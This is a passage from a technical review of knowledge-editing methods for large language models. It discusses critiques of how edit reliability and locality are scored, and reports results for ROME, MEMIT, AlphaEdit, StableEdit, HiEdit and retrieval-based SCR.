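The strongest challenge to this way of scoring came in 2025. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that the near-perfect results in the literature come largely from how researchers score edits. They cite the survey as an example of the usual practice and object to four parts of it:

1. Researchers test the model with the same bare question that they used for the edit, whereas real users often put other text around a question.
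2. They use teacher forcing, so the model always continues from the correct words and not from its own.
3. They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any mistakes that follow.
4. They give credit for partial matches.

For a correct answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_t f_{\theta_e}(t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\}$$

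This formula includes the last three practices: the model is given the correct tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$, the sum ends at $n$, and the result can be a fraction. The survey's formula for reliability looks stricter because it allows no partial credit. But EasyEdit's documentation describes the package's original evaluation as token-level teacher forcing, so EasyEdit's scores can be higher than the survey's formula would give.

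For example, suppose a researcher edits a model to say that an engineer works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The edit fails, and the model would still answer "Harvard University". If each word is one token, teacher forcing goes like this:

| Correct words the model receives | Word the model predicts | Correct word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Harvard | Massachusetts | No |
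| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The failed edit scores 75% because a model given "Massachusetts" can complete the name without using any information about the engineer. Even without teacher forcing, partial credit can inflate the score of a wrong answer. If the model itself generated "Illinois Institute of Technology", three of the four words would match.

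Yang and colleagues propose a stricter evaluation called WILD. It puts the instruction "Please answer the question" before each question and lets the model write freely until it produces a stop marker, such as a full stop or a line break. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the answer is correct. The team also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing.

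These are the success rates for single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, in per cent:

| Method | Usual scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 |

FT-M fine-tunes one layer on the new answer. WISE keeps edits in a separate memory, and a router selects which questions use it. Under the usual scoring, the six methods are within about 7 points of each other, and GRACE beats ROME. Under WILD, they range from 1.2 to 61.1 and GRACE comes last, so the choice of scoring also affects which method looks best.

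Averaged over the three models in the study, reliability also fell under WILD, from 95.6 to 43.8 on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 on CounterFact, so the new dataset does not explain the drop.

### Which objection matters most

Yang and colleagues also changed the four practices separately, using five methods on Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Averaging their results over the five methods gives these success rates:

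| How the answer is produced and scored | Bare question | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, partial credit | 97.1 | 80.5 |
| Free generation, cut at the correct length, partial credit | 93.1 | 61.3 |
| Free generation, cut at the correct length, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 90.6 | 54.6 |
| Free generation to a natural stop, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 29.8 | 34.4 |

Removing the cut-off has the largest effect. With a bare question, success falls from 90.6 to 29.8 when the model has to end its answer itself, while removing teacher forcing lowers it by only 4 points. With the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowers success by 19 points and removing the cut-off lowers it by 20. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count the cut-off as part of it, because teacher forcing also gives the model the answer's length. Partial credit makes less difference,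 at 2.5 points for a bare question and 6.7 with the instruction.

The results partly support the objection to bare questions. Adding the instruction lowers the average in the first three rows but raises it in the last, because it helps most of the edited models stop generating text. FT-M rises from 20.2 to 52.8. GRACE falls from 30.1 to zero, probably because the added words move the question's internal vector outside the radius within which GRACE applies an edit.

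Some of the text that the cut-off had hidden was clearly wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". But another model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave the correct name, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and kept repeating it. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects a failure to stop rather than a failure to store the fact. ROME's objective, for example, does not reward stopping after the new answer, as its inventors describe it. Failing to stop is still a fault for anyone using the model, but it may be easier to fix than a missing fact.

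### A thousand edits in a row

Next, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, without undoing any, and then scored the model. Under WILD, average success was 12.4% on Llama-2, 8.9% on Mistral-7B and 6.5% on Llama-3. Most of the success came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5% across the three models. The other methods together averaged under 3%.

FT-M kept many of its edits but damaged almost everything else, with a locality of 0.4% on Llama-3. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged, but only about 2% of its edits worked. Under the usual scoring, its success rate would have been between 37% and 42%. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M lasts longer because it works from the model's current weights at each step. MEND's editor network and the matrix $C$ in ROME and MEMIT come from the original model, which the edited model resembles less with each step.

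Making edits in batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama-3. In a smaller test of MEMIT with five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as later batches followed.

The study covers only methods that change a model's parameters or add new ones, so it leaves out prompt-based methods such as IKE. Yang and colleagues accept that such methods may do better on their questions. Other researchers compared editing with retrieval directly in 2026.

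On 4 March 2025, the month after the Mirage preprint appeared, the Zhejiang group added the stricter evaluation to EasyEdit beside the original one, using code contributed by Wanli Yang, the preprint's first author. Some later papers report both kinds of score. Jung and colleagues made a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B and found that AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method, had a reliability of 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation. Their own method, GLIME, fell less, from 93.7% to 83.0%. On rephrased questions, however, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher with free generation (51.4%) than with teacher forcing (49.7%).

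### Do edits change what a model knows?

An edited model may not have learned a fact even if it generates the right answer in free text. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny change to a picture of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Locate-then-edit methods look for a small change to the weights that produces the new answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, such as a direct link from the subject's name to the new answer that ignores the rest of the sentence. A model with such a shortcut would still pass the usual tests of edit success, because the inserted answer is always the correct one in those tests.

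To detect it, they used prompts for which the inserted answer is wrong. For example, after an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". In a second test, they asked the model whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100.

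The results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, in per cent, are:

| Dataset | Inserted answer, normal prompt | Inserted answer, negated prompt | Correct on true-or-false test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| WikiData CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets, but the figures for KnowEdit's WikiData CounterFact dataset do not support this. MEMIT gave the inserted answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, and none of the nine methods exceeded 8.2% on Llama-3. MEMIT's edits also succeeded less often on this dataset, but the drop from 98.2 to 77.5 on normal prompts is far too small to explain the drop from 69.4 to 6.2 on negated ones.

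Other results from the same dataset do fit the shortcut argument. When the researchers inserted a negated statement ("X is not Y") and then used a normal prompt, the model still answered Y in 43.6% of cases. The edited models usually avoided writing the inserted answer after "not", but on 80.3% of negated prompts they still assigned it a higher probability than the old answer.

The negation test also lacks a control, because Liu and colleagues do not show how often the unedited model makes the same mistake with facts it learned in training. If Llama-3 often completes "The capital of France is not" with "Paris", the mistake comes partly from how the model handles negation. The 2,000 edits may also have damaged the model in ways that a single edit would not. And an edit that simply linked a name to an answer should change the subject's other properties too, but in the survey's single-edit tests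 MEMIT left most of these unchanged, so the effect of those edits depended on which property the prompt asked about, even if later edits often had the same effect when the prompt included "not".

The true-or-false test is harder to dismiss because it tests the edited fact directly. MEMIT's accuracy on CounterFact was 64.6% on Llama-3 and 37.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, although it had inserted the answer in more than 93% of cases on both models. A model's ability to write "English" after a name seems partly separate from its ability to judge that the statement is true, and an edit can change one without the other.

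This test is also flawed. The correct response is always "true", so a damaged model that called every statement true would get a perfect score. That may explain why Qwen2.5-7B, after editing with EMMET, a batch version of ROME, judged 74.1% of the statements true even though EMMET had inserted only 38.2% of the new MQuAKE answers. Adding false statements about the same subjects would show whether the model had learned the fact or had just become more likely to say "true".

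### Scoring locality

In January 2026 several of the same researchers examined how side effects are measured. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that many papers score locality by checking whether the edited model gives a reference answer from the dataset, even though the unedited model may never have given that answer. When they put 2,000 ZsRE locality questions to unedited Llama-3, its responses agreed with the reference answer only about 33% of the time. On the questions where it disagreed, it still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, so much of the score had little to do with the model's knowledge.

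Liu and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores detect damage. They reduced the weight MEMIT gives to old associations ten-thousandfold while making 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, which should make the side effects much worse. The teacher-forced score rose slightly, from 39.4 to 42.9. But the model's most probable next token stayed the same as before editing on only 29.4% of unrelated questions, down from 82.6%.

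Their proposed measure compares the model before and after the edit by calculating what share of the $k$ most probable next tokens at the end of a question stay in the top $k$. If four of the top five remain, the score is 80%. Using this measure can reverse a comparison between methods. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scores higher than MEMIT with teacher forcing (45.3 against 43.3) but lower on whether the top token stays the same (32.6 against 46.0).

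The survey's formula for locality does not use a reference answer, so this criticism applies more to later practice than to the survey's definition. However, that definition also misses shifts in probability that don't change the top answer.

The new measure may exaggerate damage in some cases, because it uses only the first token of the response. A model that used to begin "The actor was Hugo Weaving" and now begins "Hugo Weaving" gives the same answer with a different first token. Something like this may have happened in the ZsRE experiment, where the share of exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after editing with MEMIT's standard setting. The edits concerned unrelated facts, so they probably didn't teach the model those answers, but they may have taught it to reply in the dataset's short form.

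## Repeated edits and retrieval since the survey

Anyone maintaining a language model has many facts to correct, and later corrections must not undo earlier ones. Yao and colleagues therefore also tested batch editing, which makes many edits at once, and sequential editing, which makes edits one after another while keeping all the earlier ones in place.

In the batch tests, MEMIT's reliability and generalization stayed high up to 1,000 simultaneous edits, but its locality fell at that size. Memory limits restricted tests of the other methods to 100 edits. SERAC handled 100 without losing performance, while MEND and fine-tuning got worse quickly as the batch grew.

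When edits were applied one after another, ROME worked well for 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEND had declined by the 10th edit, and MEMIT declined beyond 100, though less sharply than ROME. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights unchanged, stayed fairly stable. Yao and colleagues attribute the declines to each weight change moving the model further from its original state. The Mirage study later found that, under stricter scoring, most methods kept almost none of 1,000 sequential edits.

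### Restricting where an edit can go

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove that trade-off by allowing only changes that leave the outputs for stored keys as they were. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, a change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ is harmless to them when $\Delta K_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit constructs such a change in four steps:

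1. Estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix whose eigenvalues are close to zero. These are directions that the stored keys hardly use.
3. Build a projection matrix $P$ that keeps the part of a vector lying in those directions and removes the rest.
4. Find the update of the form $\Delta P$ that best fits the new facts, with one penalty for large updates and another for changing the outputs of earlier edits.

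The resulting change to the weights is

$$RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and $R$ is the gap between the outputs the new facts need and the current ones.

For example, let $W$ be the two-dimensional identity matrix and let every stored key be a multiple of $(1,0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. To send the new key $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$, ignoring the penalty on size, AlphaEdit produces

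$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which still sends $(1,0)$ to itself. The price is that AlphaEdit can't edit a fact whose key is a multiple of $(1,0)$, because $P$ turns that key into zero.

ROME failed on OPT-13B because this same kind of matrix had no inverse. AlphaEdit depends on the unused directions that leave the matrix without an inverse. Real layers rarely have completely unused directions, so Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. Stored outputs can therefore still shift a little with each edit, and the protection covers only what the Wikipedia sample represents.

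Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 for reliability and MEMIT scored 65.65. The scoring was lenient because an edit counted as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have written something else. AlphaEdit's locality was 67.88, better than MEMIT's 51.56 but well below the unedited model's 89.48, so it did not fully protect facts about similar subjects. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's advantage in reliability was small because MEMIT already scored 98.55.

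Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used the original code and reproduced almost the same reliability, generalization and locality. When they extended the sequence to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and degraded after about 5,000. The edited models also got worse at general language tasks and at XSTest, a safety benchmark that tests which requests a model refuses. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, reliability reached 91.70 but locality fell from 85.12 to 59.97. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from a fixed sample, and that the space it leaves for edits is finite.

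### Normalizing edits as they arrive

Several newer methods keep running statistics about the edits they have made. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, analyse this step, which they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the method joins the two vectors that MEND uses, a layer's input and the gradient at its output, into one vector $z$. It then rescales every component:

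$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. If a component has averaged 2.0 over 900 edits and averages 3.0 in the next batch of 100, its running mean becomes 2.1. The method calculates the weight change from the rescaled vectors by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large changes.

Subtracting the mean helps because the gradients of different edits have a lot in common. For example, the gradients $(11,0)$ and $(10,1)$ of two edits point in nearly the same direction, so updates based on them would add up. Subtracting a running mean of $(10,0)$ leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are at right angles, so the two edits interfere much less.

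Ma and colleagues prove that normalization with ridge regression keeps the expected size of updates bounded and makes unrelated updates close to perpendicular in the long run. The proof assumes that all edits come from one distribution and that the statistics of the gradients change less and less over time. A stream of real corrections might break the first assumption when its subject changes, but their method, StableEdit, may tolerate some change of subject. It first makes a few warm-up edits to get good initial statistics, and using medical facts for these edits, instead of facts like those to be edited, changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

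They also found that the second half of a long sequence of edits went better when the method had already made the first half, presumably because the running statistics were more accurate by then.

Without normalization, StableEdit's reliability on the WikiBigEdit dataset fell from 78.90 to 39.13 for the Mistral-7B model. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse, but the unedited model scores 39.14. Generalization and locality also returned almost exactly to their unedited values, so the edits had stopped having an effect. In this test, normalization made the updates strong enough to work, but the result doesn't show that it prevented damage to the model.

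### Results up to 20,000 edits

*HiEdit* chooses which layers to change for each edit. One network ranks the candidate layers and selects half of them, and a second produces the weight changes. Training rewards the first network when changing the selected layers works better than changing all of them. The choice of layers mainly helps locality. With the same type of editor network, HiEdit scored 83.58 on reliability and 41.75 on locality, while a version that picked layers at random scored 80.12 and 33.60.

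These are reliability scores on ZsRE for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3:

| Test | Edits | Weight updates | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 20 | 34.62 | 94.47 | |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | 200 | 0.14 | 86.10 | StableEdit, 90.61 |
| *HiEdit* | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.00 | 16.22 | HiEdit, 82.10 |

AlphaEdit did far better after 20,000 edits in batches of 100 than after 8,000 edits made one at a time. The number of separate updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of facts, although the tests also differ in the exact model and settings. The kind of fact and the model matter too. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit scored 6.39 on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check, and zero on ZsRE with Mistral-7B. StableEdit scored 97.89 on FEVER and 87.39 on ZsRE.

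HiEdit was also tested on up to 20,000 edits. In the reported results, AlphaEdit had declined markedly by 8,000 edits, while HiEdit remained strong at 20,000 and stayed close to the unedited model on six general language tasks. Ma and colleagues tested up to 500,000 edits on WikiBigEdit, where StableEdit's reliability on Llama-3 was 72.44.

All of these figures depend on generous scoring. *HiEdit*'s ZsRE score gives partial credit for each token of the correct answer that the model ranks first. Ma and colleagues follow earlier papers, and their unedited Llama-3 scores 36.76 for answers it has not yet been taught, which suggests that they also give credit token by token. Locality on ZsRE is also hard to interpret. StableEdit scores 48.23 and the unedited model 38.93, which would be impossible if the score measured how many answers stayed the same. It appears to measure agreement with the dataset's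 reference answers, as in the cases Liu and colleagues criticised.

On CounterFact, whether AlphaEdit or HiEdit ranks higher depends on the scoring method. After 8,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored 73.06 and HiEdit 66.53 when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. When the answer's tokens had to be the model's top predictions, HiEdit scored 31.66 and AlphaEdit 11.64.

### Why a small change might do large damage

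Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason to expect trouble from changing weights. Their paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, starts from the internal vectors that a layer produces for $n$ different prompts. These vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a number $\sigma_k$, such that the typical size of the vectors along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ along that direction, the change relative to the typical size is

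$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Ren and colleagues used 100,000 prompts, so $\sqrt n$ is about 316. The largest $\sigma_k$ was 504.9 and the smallest 0.00012. If an edit moves the vector by 0.01 along both directions, $R_k$ is about 0.006 for the direction with the largest $\sigma_k$ and about 26,000 for the one with the smallest. If many edits move the vector the same way, $R_k$ grows in proportion to their number.

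The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The model's internal vectors have some very weak directions.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The main directions stay roughly the same as edits accumulate.

The last of these assumptions soon fails for some methods. The alignment of the ten strongest directions in one layer was 0.274 after 20 ROME edits, where 1 means unchanged, but still 0.973 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Ren and colleagues accept that the assumption holds only for short runs, and argue that shifting directions would make the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

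A large $R_k$ doesn't necessarily make the model's answers worse, because a large relative change along a weak direction does no harm if the later layers don't use that direction. Ren and colleagues correlate $R_k$ with editing performance over a sequence of edits. The correlation with reliability was $-0.96$ for MEMIT and $-0.86$ for ROME, but only $-0.20$ for AlphaEdit. Since both $R_k$ and the damage tend to grow with the number of edits, they could be correlated even if changes along the weak directions didn't cause the damage.

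The measurements also raise doubts. After one AlphaEdit edit, the average $R_k$ at layer 15 was 20.9, but nearly all of it came from a single direction with a value of 81,100, while the other 4,095 directions averaged about 1.1. For AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, the average change to the vectors was 2.64 at layer 15 and 9.00 at layer 30, then 0.53 or less at layer 31. Three methods that calculate their updates differently would be unlikely to give identical figures, so something other than the edits may have caused much of the measured change. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis. Their experiments on edited models are stronger evidence and do not depend on the theory.

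### Editing compared with retrieval

In those experiments, the alternative to editing was Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores new facts as text, retrieves those that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The models generated their answers freely, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded them as correct or incorrect. Its grades matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

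One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. These are its scores on ZsRE after sequential edits, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 |
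| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 |
| SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 |

Locality here is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. SCR scores 15.50%, the same as the unedited model, while AlphaEdit scores about half that. This share can stay the same even when individual answers change. In a separate check of the exact tokens after sequential edits, SCR left only 45.96% of unrelated answers identical, compared with 100% for GRACE and 1.31% for AlphaEdit. Some of SCR's changes may be harmless rewording, but its locality is far from perfect by the survey's definition.

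Reasoning can lead a model to reject an edit. After an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model began its response with "Dagobert? Wait, no" and eventually settled on Clovis I, so the edit had changed the first word of the response but not the conclusion.

AlphaEdit preserved the model's general reasoning. After 100 edits, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.12, compared with 53.47 before editing, while with ROME and MEND it fell to zero. This is a clear exception to Ren and colleagues' conclusion that changing parameters consistently degrades a model's core abilities. However, AlphaEdit was sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the strength of one penalty raised its reliability after sequential edits from 37.20 to 66.72.

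Retrieval makes every prompt longer and slows every answer. With 100 stored facts, SCR took 1.67 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 for a model edited with AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit needed 14.07 seconds to make each edit and SCR needed almost none. At those speeds, the edited model would have to answer about 17 questions per edit before it saved time overall. On Llama-3.1, SCR's reliability fell from 95.0 with 100 facts to 84.8 with 1,000. Combining it with AlphaEdit at 1,000 facts left reliability about the same (85.3) but reduced portability from 46.3 to 29.5.

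Ren and colleagues say their results do not rule out parameter editing, which may still work under careful constraints or with better regularization. Their comparison leaves out StableEdit and HiEdit, the methods that lasted longest in the tests above. The StableEdit and HiEdit studies, in turn, did not compare their methods with retrieval.

Putting facts in the prompt already had an advantage in the survey, though IKE's lead on one-hop questions was small. On GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, IKE scored 58.97 and ROME 51.03. In Ren and colleagues' tests on the reasoning model, SCR's portability after a single edit was 41.87, compared with 17.99 for ROME, the best of the methods that change weights. Accumulated damage can't explain a gap that appears after one edit, so the stricter scoring and the different model are more likely causes. SCR also had a harder task than IKE because it had to find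 the relevant fact among all the others in its memory.
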